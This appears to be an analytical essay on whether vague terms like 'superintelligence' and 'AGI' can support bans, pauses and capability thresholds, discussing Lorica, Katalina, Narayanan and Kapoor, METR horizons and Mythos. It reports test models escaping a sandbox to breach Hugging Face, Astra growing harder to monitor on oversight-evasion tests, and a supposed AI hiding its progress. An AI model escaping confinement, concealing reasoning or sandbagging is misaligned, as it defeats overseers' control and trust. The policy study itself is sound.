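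Neither version would catch a dangerous model from a small company, the case described in Newsom's second premise. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that if such capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the largest developers might no longer be enough. They think it would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems would have risks of their own, but admit that they have no very good answer for how to regulate the rest.

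## Proposals to ban superintelligence or pause self-improvement: is the term too vague?

The Statement on Superintelligence, a thirty-word appeal that the non-profit Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, contains no number for critics to attack, unlike proposals for compute thresholds. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. The institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, lists the organisers' worries, from the loss of jobs and civil liberties to human extinction.

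More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, signed the call to ban superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that the signatories ranged from the prince and AI pioneer Hinton to Steve Bannon. One signatory explained in Asia Times that they wanted a global ban, whereas a 2023 open letter had called for a temporary pause.

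The Statement's thirty words do not define superintelligence, and critics of such proposals have objected to this. In a November 2026 essay on plans to pause self-improving AI or prohibit superintelligence, *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the technology writer Ben Lorica (2026) wrote that without "a clear, enforceable definition" he was "not sure what a ban would actually prohibit". A month before the Statement, a lawyer who posts on the forum LessWrong as Katalina had made a similar complaint about calls to ban artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work). *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (Katalina, 2025) argues that until somebody defines the banned thing properly, talk of a ban "is rhetoric", though useful rhetoric.

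The word "superintelligence" is vague but still meaningful, like "heap" or "child". The preamble to the Statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A spam filter clearly doesn't fit that description, and a machine that did better work than every living scientist, lawyer and general clearly would. Systems that beat the best experts at some tasks and fail at others are harder to classify, because people could disagree about when "some" becomes "essentially all".

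The word "development" causes more trouble. A ban on developing superintelligence has to stop work on something that does not exist yet, and a company training its next model can honestly say that it is building a better coding assistant. Even a precise definition of superintelligence would not be enough for an inspector to identify which of this year's training runs will produce one. This is a serious objection to any ban, and it doesn't depend on the boundary being vague.

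Vagueness matters less in a petition than in a law, because the signatories were telling governments what they wanted and officials would have to write the law. Telling them they may not object to superintelligence until they can say exactly where it starts makes the same mistake as the questioner in Thouless's beard example. A critic may still fairly ask whether the signatories agree about the clear cases. If some of them thought they were calling for a ban on the next version of ChatGPT and others on a machine decades away, 50,000 signatures would show less agreement than they appear to.

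### Pausing self-improvement

Lorica's main target is a pause on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. He distinguishes a system that makes one bounded improvement from one that improves the process for making further improvements. He then asks whether it counts as recursive self-improvement if engineers use a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself, to improve a training pipeline, and whether it counts if the agent also runs the experiments and selects the best results.

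These questions resemble the argument of the beard, but each answer makes a much bigger difference than a single hair. Lorica's cases are ordinary jobs at an AI company. A pause that covered them would halt a lot of routine engineering, and one that excluded them all might halt very little, so legislators have to answer his questions before anyone can know what the law would do. Lorica says he thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely and is wary of new regulation, which is a reason to check his examples, but they are sound.

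His own distinction does not settle them, however. A training pipeline produces the next model, so an agent that improves the pipeline has improved the process behind further improvements, even if an engineer told it exactly what to fix. It may be more useful to ask how much of the cycle runs without a person. At one end, an agent corrects a bug that somebody pointed out. At the other, a system designs its successor, trains it and sets it to work on the model after that, all without anyone's approval. A law could draw a line between these two, for example by forbidding any large training run that an AI system designed and no named employee approved. Employees might approve runs without reading the plans. That would also be a good objection, but it concerns enforcement rather than vagueness.

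Lorica is open to some of the proposed lines. He considers it more practical to require companies to evaluate their internal models before using them to develop successors, but he asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a company's own assessment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals to make companies deploy a model publicly for three to nine months before using it for internal research, because public use may not show what the model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. He sees short delays to finish safety tests as a reasonable compromise.

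### How much stronger is much stronger?

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, opposes a general pause but proposed a delay of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Among other measures, he wants a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

A statute that requires a wait for stronger models would have to specify what they must be stronger than. Comparing each model with its predecessor would expose the law to the sorites paradox. Suppose the wait applies only to a model at least twice as strong as its predecessor, on whatever scale the regulator uses. A company that improves its models by 20% at a time never has to wait, although after four such steps its latest model is 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, times as strong as the one it started with. The law can avoid this problem by comparing each new model with the last one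 that went through the wait. The fourth model then triggers the rule, and dividing the same progress into smaller steps would not avoid it.

The regulator also needs a scale. One candidate comes from METR, a non-profit that gives AI agents software tasks and records how long each task would take a human expert. An agent's score is the length of task that it completes at least half the time, so "much stronger" could mean a score twice as high. But *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* (Bello, 2026) reports that in May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 17 hours and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16. Those tasks could not have shown whether a later model had reached 34 hours. "Twice as strong" would be a clear enough rule, but the regulator would need longer tasks to apply it.

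The factor could just as well be 1.9 as two, but the difference matters little when a company just over the line loses only two or three months. The drafters would need a much better line if crossing it meant prison.

### Fair notice

Criminal laws need to be more precise because people are entitled to know beforehand whether an act is a crime, a principle lawyers call fair notice. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the US Supreme Court barred Oklahoma from enforcing a law that punished state contractors for paying less than "the current rate" of wages in "the locality". Employers in any one place paid a range of rates, and the boundaries of a locality were unclear, so contractors could only guess which wages were legal. Vague offences also leave police and prosecutors to decide case by case whom to pursue.

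Fair notice does not require a sharp line. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the US Supreme Court declined to strike down the criminal part of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, for vagueness. Justice Holmes observed that the law is full of cases in which a man's fate depends on his correctly estimating "some matter of degree". In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the court said that it tolerates more vagueness in a law with civil penalties than in one with criminal penalties, and that a law is less likely to be struck down for vagueness if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing.

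*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is the most difficult case for proposals to make building superintelligence a crime. The court struck down a sentencing clause about crimes that involve a "serious potential risk" of injury, and rejected the idea that a vague provision survives merely because some conduct clearly falls under it. Pointing to clear cases of superintelligence refutes the claim that the term means nothing, but it may not be enough to defend a criminal statute that uses the term.

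Treaties usually need more precise terms than petitions, because each government that signs has to be able to tell whether the others are cheating. They can usually be less precise than criminal offences, because the signatories can consult each other, add technical annexes and set up an inspectorate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 never defines "nuclear weapon". This works partly because an explosive chain reaction is distinctive and borderline bombs are rare. Superintelligence would have many more borderline cases, so a treaty against it could not rely as much on an undefined term.

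A legislature can also use a loose term and have an agency define it more precisely before anyone is punished. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took roughly this approach in a bill they unveiled in September 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would have to submit plans to the department in advance and get its approval before releasing anything to the public.

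### Banning the precursors

Katalina thinks that loose wording is fatal in this field, even if it is harmless elsewhere. The essay goes after proposals that define the banned technology by its result, as whatever AI companies develop "that could lead to human extinction". The argument runs as follows:

1. A ban on something that could end humanity has to work before the harm occurs.
2. A rule defined by the harm cannot apply until the harm has happened, when nobody is left to enforce it.
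3. Ordinary law can live with fuzzy terms because society survives a wrong verdict, and because the threat of prison keeps people well away from the line.
4. A ban on AGI would probably follow the model of the EU's AI Act, with fines that companies can treat as a business cost. They would work up to the edge of any fuzzy term, as multinationals do with tax.
5. The law should therefore name measurable precursors, meaning the capabilities that make the catastrophe possible, and hold developers strictly liable for them, whatever their intentions.

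The second step is too strong. "Could lead to extinction" describes a risk, and the law often acts on risks before anything has gone wrong. Police can stop a drunk driver who has not hit anyone because they have a breath test and a legal limit. Officials have no agreed test for whether a model could cause human extinction, and that is a better reason than Katalina's for wanting precursors. The fifth step also makes precision more important, because a developer who can be liable without intending harm has a greater need for a rule that gives clear warning.

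Katalina uses nuclear treaties as a model and argues that they succeeded because they used exact figures to ban "specific precursor states and activities". Most of the figures are right, but they serve different purposes from the one the essay gives them.

| Figure cited | Where it comes from | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium | The "significant quantities" of the International Atomic Energy Agency | Helps inspectors decide how often and how closely to check a country's material |
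| Zero-yield tests | The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not in force | Sums up how governments read a ban on "any" nuclear explosion; the text contains no figure |
| 500 kg carried 300 km | The Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987, a political understanding and not a treaty | Tells member governments which missile exports they should normally refuse |

The uranium figure needs correcting. The agency counts 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 inside the enriched uranium, which means 125 kg of metal at 20%, the lowest enrichment that qualifies. More importantly, neither quantity is a limit on what a country may own. Japan has no nuclear weapons and legally owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium, over 5,000 times the essay's 8 kg. A bomb can also be made with less than 8 kg. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg, and the agency's figure allows for material lost in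 manufacture.

The regime's founders also had reasons for the missile figures. They took 500 kg as about the weight of a simple early warhead, and 300 km as about the shortest range that would matter in a strategic attack. In the early 1990s they extended the controls to missiles with the same range but smaller payloads, because chemical and biological weapons can weigh far less.

The nuclear precedent supports a slightly different approach from the one Katalina wants. Governments banned nuclear weapons without defining the term, and used numerical thresholds to decide which stockpiles to inspect and which exports to stop. When a threshold missed something, they could revise it without renegotiating the ban.

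Katalina's candidates for AI, offered only as illustrations, are autonomous replication, the ability to acquire resources on a large scale, and systematic deception. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal from the same month, also suggested self-replication. An inspector can weigh plutonium but would have to design a test for deception, and Bello cites the International AI Safety Report's finding that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The Sanders–Casar bill shows how hard the drafting is. It would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which in Roll Call's summary include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Read literally, the deception criterion covers any chatbot that can bluff in a game of poker.

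A commenter in Tokyo also raised a good objection to Katalina's fourth step, in a reply to the Substack copy of the essay. The commenter described the Japanese tax authority as far readier than its Western counterparts to punish companies for getting as close to the line as they can. It does this, the commenter said, by keeping the line ambiguous and enforcing the spirit of the law. It also publishes answers to companies' questions and stands by them unless a company exploits them in bad faith. This is one person's experience, and the commenter admits that the method invites corruption if officials are less professional. But it suggests that precision can make a rule easier to evade. A regulator that imposes fines might reasonably trade some precision for deterrence, but a criminal court has much less room to do so because criminal law requires fair notice.

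### One clause, worded loosely and then numerically

An opponent could call a law against developing "AI that exceeds human cognition across domains" too vague because it doesn't specify which humans the AI must exceed or in how many domains. Roll Call describes the Sanders–Casar ban in similar terms.

Whether the clause is too vague depends on how it will be used. It is good enough as an instruction to a new department that has to write detailed rules, because it has clear cases and gives officials a goal. If prosecutors are to use it directly, the opponent is right, and the drafters should concede the point and supply more precise wording.

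Another commenter on the Substack copy quotes figures from a proposed ban. It would prohibit training any model with more than 10¹² parameters, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and any model expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. An opponent might complain that 86% is arbitrary and ask what changes between 85% and 86%. The drafters can answer the complaint by saying that nothing does, that 85% or 87% would have worked equally well, and that a developer can at least tell whether the ban covers its model.

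OpenAI reported a score of 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, and hardly anyone thinks that GPT-4 exceeded human cognition across domains. The proposed score limit is therefore far too low to identify superintelligence, and moving it by a point or two would not help. The commenter accepts that the limits may be far too strict, or too lax if better methods one day allow people to train a superintelligence on a desktop computer, but argues for caution because a limit set too high could end in extinction. That is a reasonable argument for a low limit, but such a limit would ban a kind of model that millions of people have used for years, and its supporters should describe it that way.

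If the opponent then says that the numbers have failed and only a definition in words could capture superintelligence, the argument has returned to its starting point, as Walton described. The drafters can avoid this by stating what is forbidden in words and using the numbers as a rebuttable presumption, as the EU does. They can also ask the opponent which criterion would be acceptable. Lorica could answer, since he has already said which rules he finds workable.

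### When every AI system is "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Under the order, federal agencies must write "super intelligence" or "SI" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'* (Kitson, 2026) quotes the order's reason, which is that the new term better captures "the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities of these technologies". A week earlier, at the United Nations, Trump had complained that the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake.

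The executive order applies the name "super intelligence" to everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. According to the law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"*, that means any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that people have set. This definition includes spam filters. Existing statutes keep their wording for now, but the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

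Bello objects that if every AI system is already superintelligent, the word "can no longer mark 'a line'" beyond which more capable systems would need closer checks. Previously, the word had a fairly settled use for AI that is "smarter than humans across the board", a definition Bello takes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The marketing professor Jean-Pierre Dubé made a similar point to Newsweek and predicted that the new name would not catch on unless technology leaders adopted it. The US government has nonetheless been pressing other governments to use it. In October the International Monetary Fund's steering committee avoided both terms in a statement about "advanced intelligence technologies".

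The order does not commit the continuum fallacy, because it does not argue that spam filters and superhuman machines are alike for lack of a sharp boundary between them. But it has the same effect as accepting that argument, since people are left with one word for both ends of the scale. The old word had no precise boundary either, but people who heard it knew which end of the scale the speaker was worried about.

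Bello's complaint is strongest where the word is used without a definition. A criminal statute or a treaty can define its own terms, so its drafters could write out "AI that outperforms all humans at nearly all cognitive tasks" and lose only a short name. The 50,000 people who signed the Statement relied on readers already knowing what superintelligence meant. As the federal government now uses the word, it covers spam filters, so the signatories would be asking for a ban on those too.

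## The argument that AGI is not a milestone: does capability rise without a break?

People who want to ban AGI or superintelligence assume that building it would be a momentous event. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny this in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They wrote it soon after OpenAI released o3, a reasoning model that could search the web and run code. Some commentators had called o3 AGI, and sceptics usually reply to such claims that nobody agrees on a definition. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is true but misses the point. They argue that if AGI were such an important milestone, it should be obvious when somebody had built it.

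"AGI is not a milestone" argues that AGI would be harder to observe than the first atomic bomb and slower to have an effect. The bomb clearly worked, and it soon helped to end a war.

The arrival of AGI would be hard to observe because every kind of definition has a serious flaw. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor object that this describes the world as much as the system, since an AI's success as a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it experiment on patients. Definitions that require humanlike understanding are very hard to test. Exam scores are easy to measure, but defining AGI by them encourages developers to build systems that pass exams without being much use at work.

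Narayanan and Kapoor expect no sudden effects either. They expect AI to take decades to spread, as electricity and computers did, because firms have to develop products, train staff and reorganise work. They argue that the first country to build AGI would not dominate the others, because the knowledge would quickly cross borders. They think that whether people lose control of AI depends on its power (what people allow it to do), not its capability (which tasks it can solve), and that people can withhold power from even a very capable system. They also doubt that AGI would lead straight to runaway self-improvement, since AI research has to wait for data, computing power and real-world experiments.

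Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a company's declaration of AGI "is not an actionable event". It should not change how businesses plan, which safety measures we need or how policymakers react. They think governments should drop the idea of a "Manhattan Project for AGI" and help firms to adopt AI productively and safely. They also think export controls on chips would achieve little, because a lead of a few months hardly matters in a process that takes decades. They admit that they could be wrong about self-improvement, so they want early warning systems for it, but they add that no definition of AGI captures it.

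### A contract that depended on AGI

When the essay appeared, a declaration of AGI would have had large consequences for Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI since 2019. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that their agreement would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

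The charter's definition was too vague to settle a dispute over so much money. Willison quotes a press report that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. That is an absurd test of intelligence, but the companies chose the figure because it was the most that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. Microsoft would therefore keep its rights until the technology could generate enough profit to pay those investors in full.

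In October, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms that required an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI, but its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue still depended on the panel's verdict. The companies removed this dependence in April 2026. Under the revised terms (OpenAI, 2026), Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI shares revenue with it through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean the AGI clause no longer applied.

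Four months later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and confirmed that it no longer triggered anything in a contract, according to a press report quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* noted that the launch materials left out OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work, although OpenAI defines AGI by performance at such work.

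Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted this fairly well. Brockman's remarks changed nothing between the two companies, and outsiders had no good way to check them. But a declaration can be actionable if people attach consequences to it in advance. The claim that AGI would have "no implications for businesses" was wrong about Microsoft in May 2025 and became right only because the companies rewrote their contract.

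A different judgement about Astra did have consequences. OpenAI found that Astra was its first model to reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, meaning it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety testing and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. "Critical" has borderline cases too, but OpenAI had described the ability it was worried about and was prepared to act on it.

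### Does the essay infer too much?

Part of the essay looks like the continuum fallacy. Narayanan and Kapoor write that AGI is unobservable because no clear capability threshold "has particular significance", and they conclude that its arrival should not affect anyone's plans. This would be a bad inference on its own. Economists often cannot tell that a recession has started until months later, and nobody can name the day a slowdown becomes serious, but finance ministers still prepare for recessions and respond to them.

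The essay's best defence is that it does not depend on this inference. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become much more capable, and never suggest that weak and strong systems are alike. They base their advice to ignore declarations of AGI on claims about how technology spreads and how people can control it, which evidence could support or refute. The essay can also help readers avoid the opposite error. An investor makes that error by relying on the label "AGI" to conclude that the first model to receive it will be quite unlike the model released just before.

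Many AI researchers think that AI could gain an ability long before that ability has its full impact. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a large survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Rewording such questions can move the answers by ten or fifteen years, much less than the 69-year gap between those dates.

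The essay goes too far when it extends the argument to safety. The distinction between capability and power works badly for hacking, because people often withhold power from a system by confining it behind a barrier they hope it cannot break. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had given the models access to those systems, but they were capable enough to get it. A model that can do this needs stronger safeguards whether or not anyone calls it AGI.

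Sarma and colleagues also hold that AGI is a family of related concepts rather than one well-defined threshold, but they draw a more useful conclusion. They advise governments to choose concrete signs that would make them reconsider their plans, such as an AI system independently completing software projects that last several weeks, or the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor's objections to the term "AGI" do not apply to triggers like these.

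### Ability, success and harm

Whether such triggers give enough warning depends on how suddenly things change, which depends on what we measure. *Ability* is how well a model does the basic parts of a job, measured, for example, by how often it gets a single step right. *Success* is how often it completes the whole job. *Harm* is the damage done in the world, which also depends on who has the model, what they want and how well other people have defended themselves. Ability can rise smoothly without success or harm doing the same.

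Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Accuracy at each step | Success at ten steps | Success at fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3% | almost 0% |
| 0.80 | 11% | almost 0% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 61% |

When accuracy at each step rises from 0.70 to 0.95, success at the ten-step task rises from about 3% to about 60%. Someone watching only the fifty-step task would see much less progress until accuracy passed 0.95, and then a rapid rise, even though nothing special happens at any particular level of accuracy.

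In real tasks, an agent that notices its mistakes can often correct them, so it succeeds more often than the formula predicts. An attacker who loses nothing by failing can also keep trying. With 100 independent attempts at the ten-step task, the chance of at least one success rises from about 9% to about 94% as accuracy at each step rises from 0.50 to 0.70, even though a single attempt still nearly always fails. A safety tester who ran the task ten times on the model with 0.70 accuracy would have about a 75% chance of seeing no success, and might easily conclude that the model was harmless.

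So even if ability rises smoothly, risk can rise steeply.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had a similar dispute in 2022 and 2023 about much weaker models than today's. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger models had it. The paper plotted test scores for several families of language models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM, against the computing used to train each model. On dozens of tasks, the scores stayed close to the level of random guessing over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. Smaller versions of GPT-3, for example, could do almost no two- and three-digit arithmetic, but a version with 13 billion parameters did clearly better.

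In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps came from how researchers had marked the answers. Marking by exact match measures success at the whole task, so a sum with one wrong digit gets no credit. When they gave models from the GPT-3 family new arithmetic problems and marked each answer by how many corrections it needed, scores rose smoothly with model size. Using more test questions, they also found that the smaller models sometimes got sums completely right, but so rarely that a short test would usually have given them a score of zero.

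They then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first. Finally, they created apparent emergent abilities in image-processing models by choosing a measure that hid the gradual improvement.

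This is good evidence that the underlying ability had often risen smoothly. The jumps in success could still matter, since an accountant, for example, has little use for a total with one wrong digit. Wei and colleagues had already suggested that exact-match marking might hide gradual progress, but they doubted that this explained everything, because some jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks. The two papers differ less than their titles suggest about what a user of these models would have noticed.

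### Time horizons and Mythos Preview

METR's time horizons provide a longer record of success at whole tasks. A time horizon is the length of software task that an AI agent can complete half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Sarma and colleagues report that in December 2025 METR put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours, above the trend.

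At the seven-month rate, a model released four and a half months after Opus 4.5 would have had a horizon of seven to eight hours. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview at about that point, in April 2026, and METR estimated an early version's horizon at 17 hours, the figure Bello reported. So progress was considerably faster than the old trend, but we can't tell exactly how much faster from METR's tasks, because 17 hours is beyond the range they measure reliably.

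METR acknowledges other limits to the method. Its tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that can be scored automatically, and agents did worse on the messier ones. A 50% success rate is also too low for many uses. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks a model could complete 80% of the time were only about a fifth as long as those it could complete half the time.

Mythos Preview is the best recent candidate for a sudden jump, especially in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence in June. According to a summary on the site jc-aiwiki, the review found a large, real gain in the ability to develop exploits, the programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear whether Mythos was much better at finding flaws, because a surge in spending could also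 explain the large increase in reported flaws.

Being seven months ahead means progress at the earlier rate would have reached the same level about seven months later. That is a serious problem for anyone who had planned to have defences ready by then, but it can happen without a break in the curve. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. We would expect this pattern if steady gains on single steps were compounding, although other explanations are possible.

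According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*, the institute, a British government body, estimated in November 2025 that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend. The Decoder could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* reports another notable jump with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos Preview. Two jumps so close together suggest a steeper curve slightly more than a single break, but a handful of models is too few to settle the question.

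In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that Mythos was not a break in the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but that developers' renewed ability to build larger models effectively was a break. Mowshowitz also thought that AI had crossed a threshold at which its hacking ability was "quite scary". These views are consistent, because a capability can rise smoothly and still have abrupt consequences once it reaches a certain level.

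In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that early fears of widespread hacking looked exaggerated a month after the model's release. But a month is a short time, and Anthropic had limited the model to a few large technology companies, so most criminals could not have used it. The lack of widespread harm that month was therefore weak evidence about what Mythos could do.

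The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed in July, is a problem for the essay's argument about slow diffusion. Businesses may well take decades to reorganise around AI, but the models involved in the breach were still in testing, so some kinds of harm can occur before anyone adopts the technology.

### Should the law apply only to leaps?

In The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* (2025), Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, argues that governments should focus AI regulation on "qualitatively new capabilities" and mostly use existing laws for familiar problems that AI makes worse. He calls this the "threshold breach" principle. It counts as a breach if AI lets people without scientific training design biological weapons, but deepfakes don't count because Frazier places them on the same continuum as earlier misinformation.

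If the principle requires a natural division in ability, like the one between chlorine and argon, regulators may find very few. Even Mythos Preview was only some months ahead of a trend. A series of models that reached the same level in small steps would be just as dangerous, but no step would look like a leap, so a regulator who waited for one might never act.

Frazier comes close to the continuum fallacy when he discusses deepfakes. A cheap, convincing video of a politician may cause far more trouble than a clumsy photomontage, even if both are on the same continuum. But he adds that existing laws, with modest changes, can largely deal with deepfakes. That claim may be wrong, but it is the right kind of reason, and it would be just as relevant if deepfakes had appeared overnight.

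The proposal works better as a test of whether current laws are adequate. Frazier's definition covers abilities that were previously "impractical" as well as impossible, and abilities that only a few well-funded groups had. He argues that inspectors can roughly keep track of which governments obtain dangerous chemicals, but could never watch every person who might want them. Even if the difficulty of making weapons falls smoothly, this monitoring will fail at some point. Lawmakers can look for signs of that failure without first finding a break in AI's abilities.

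Privacy is Frazier's hardest case. He calls it a real breach when AI infers from shopping records that a customer is pregnant, because she never agreed to share that information. But retailers were already making such predictions with ordinary statistics in the early 2010s. Frazier accepts that reasonable people might see this as only an intensification of an old problem, and he describes his framework as a guide rather than a rigid classification. A guide is enough to help an agency decide what to investigate, but the mandatory security tests he also wants would need a more definite rule, because a company has to know whether its model must be tested.

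### Smooth but too fast

Some AI safety researchers think it would help a great deal if capability rose without a break. *Continuity Assumptions*, a 2022 forum post, gives the main reason. Even a very steep continuous rise should produce intermediate systems that a sudden jump would skip, such as models that try to deceive people but do it badly. Developers who kept testing for deception could notice the trend, learn from the failures and slow down or stop before a model became good at it.

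The post also warns that "continuity does not imply safety". One commenter imagined a new method that takes an AI from a preschooler's intelligence to superintelligence in 24 hours. Its progress would be continuous, but nobody would have time to learn from the intermediate systems. The author replied that developers could still stop in time if their oversight was fast enough, which makes safety depend on good oversight as well as continuity. Another commenter pointed out that an AI might hide its progress by pretending to have stopped improving at about human level. Others observed that a steep rise is no better in practice than a sudden one if it happens faster than people can respond.

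A smooth rise in capability also does not determine the order in which abilities arrive. AI could become able to do enormous damage before it can help people prevent that damage.

It is also not always clear in advance which measure to watch. Schaeffer and colleagues found smooth curves behind some apparent jumps, but only after other researchers had reported the jumps. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who expect an abrupt change, reportedly hold a similar view. According to one comment on the forum post, they accept that people will be able to draw some smooth curves afterwards, but doubt that these will be the curves with the most practical impact.

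The warning that a smooth rise in capability gives depends on how often someone measures it. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task 3% of the time, mistakes are equally likely throughout the task, and a regulator tests the latest models once a year. At the next test, the success rate will be about 29% if time horizons double every eight months, and about 55% if they double every 4.7 months. Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms society in the late 2020s, and recommend tracking several indicators in real time.

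More frequent tests help only if they reveal what a model is doing. Fried reports that OpenAI acknowledged GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor in evaluations of whether it could evade oversight. The company said that Astra still appeared to struggle to conceal the reasoning it needed for complex tasks, but called the decline in monitorability serious. If that decline continues, developers may build the intermediate systems that *Continuity Assumptions* describes without recognising them.

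## Anthropic's capability thresholds: what to do when it is unclear whether a line is crossed

A developer that expects its models to improve smoothly still has to decide when to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 used if-then commitments for this. If a model exceeded a described level of ability, such as being able to help people make dangerous weapons, Anthropic would have to protect it better against misuse and theft. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 as the ordinary set and ASL-3 as a stricter one. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it intended them for models still several generations away.

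In its announcement of version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds made safeguards a requirement for launching its own models. It also hoped that reaching an important threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to require safeguards too.

Both uses depend on being able to tell whether a model has crossed the line. The original policy allowed for error with a "scaling buffer", so that a model would trigger a warning in tests well before it became dangerous. In its online change log, Anthropic (2026) admits that by October 2024 it had not designed its tests in one field to provide this buffer, and that its methods could not predict with confidence how close a model was to the line. It relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

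### Treating the line as crossed

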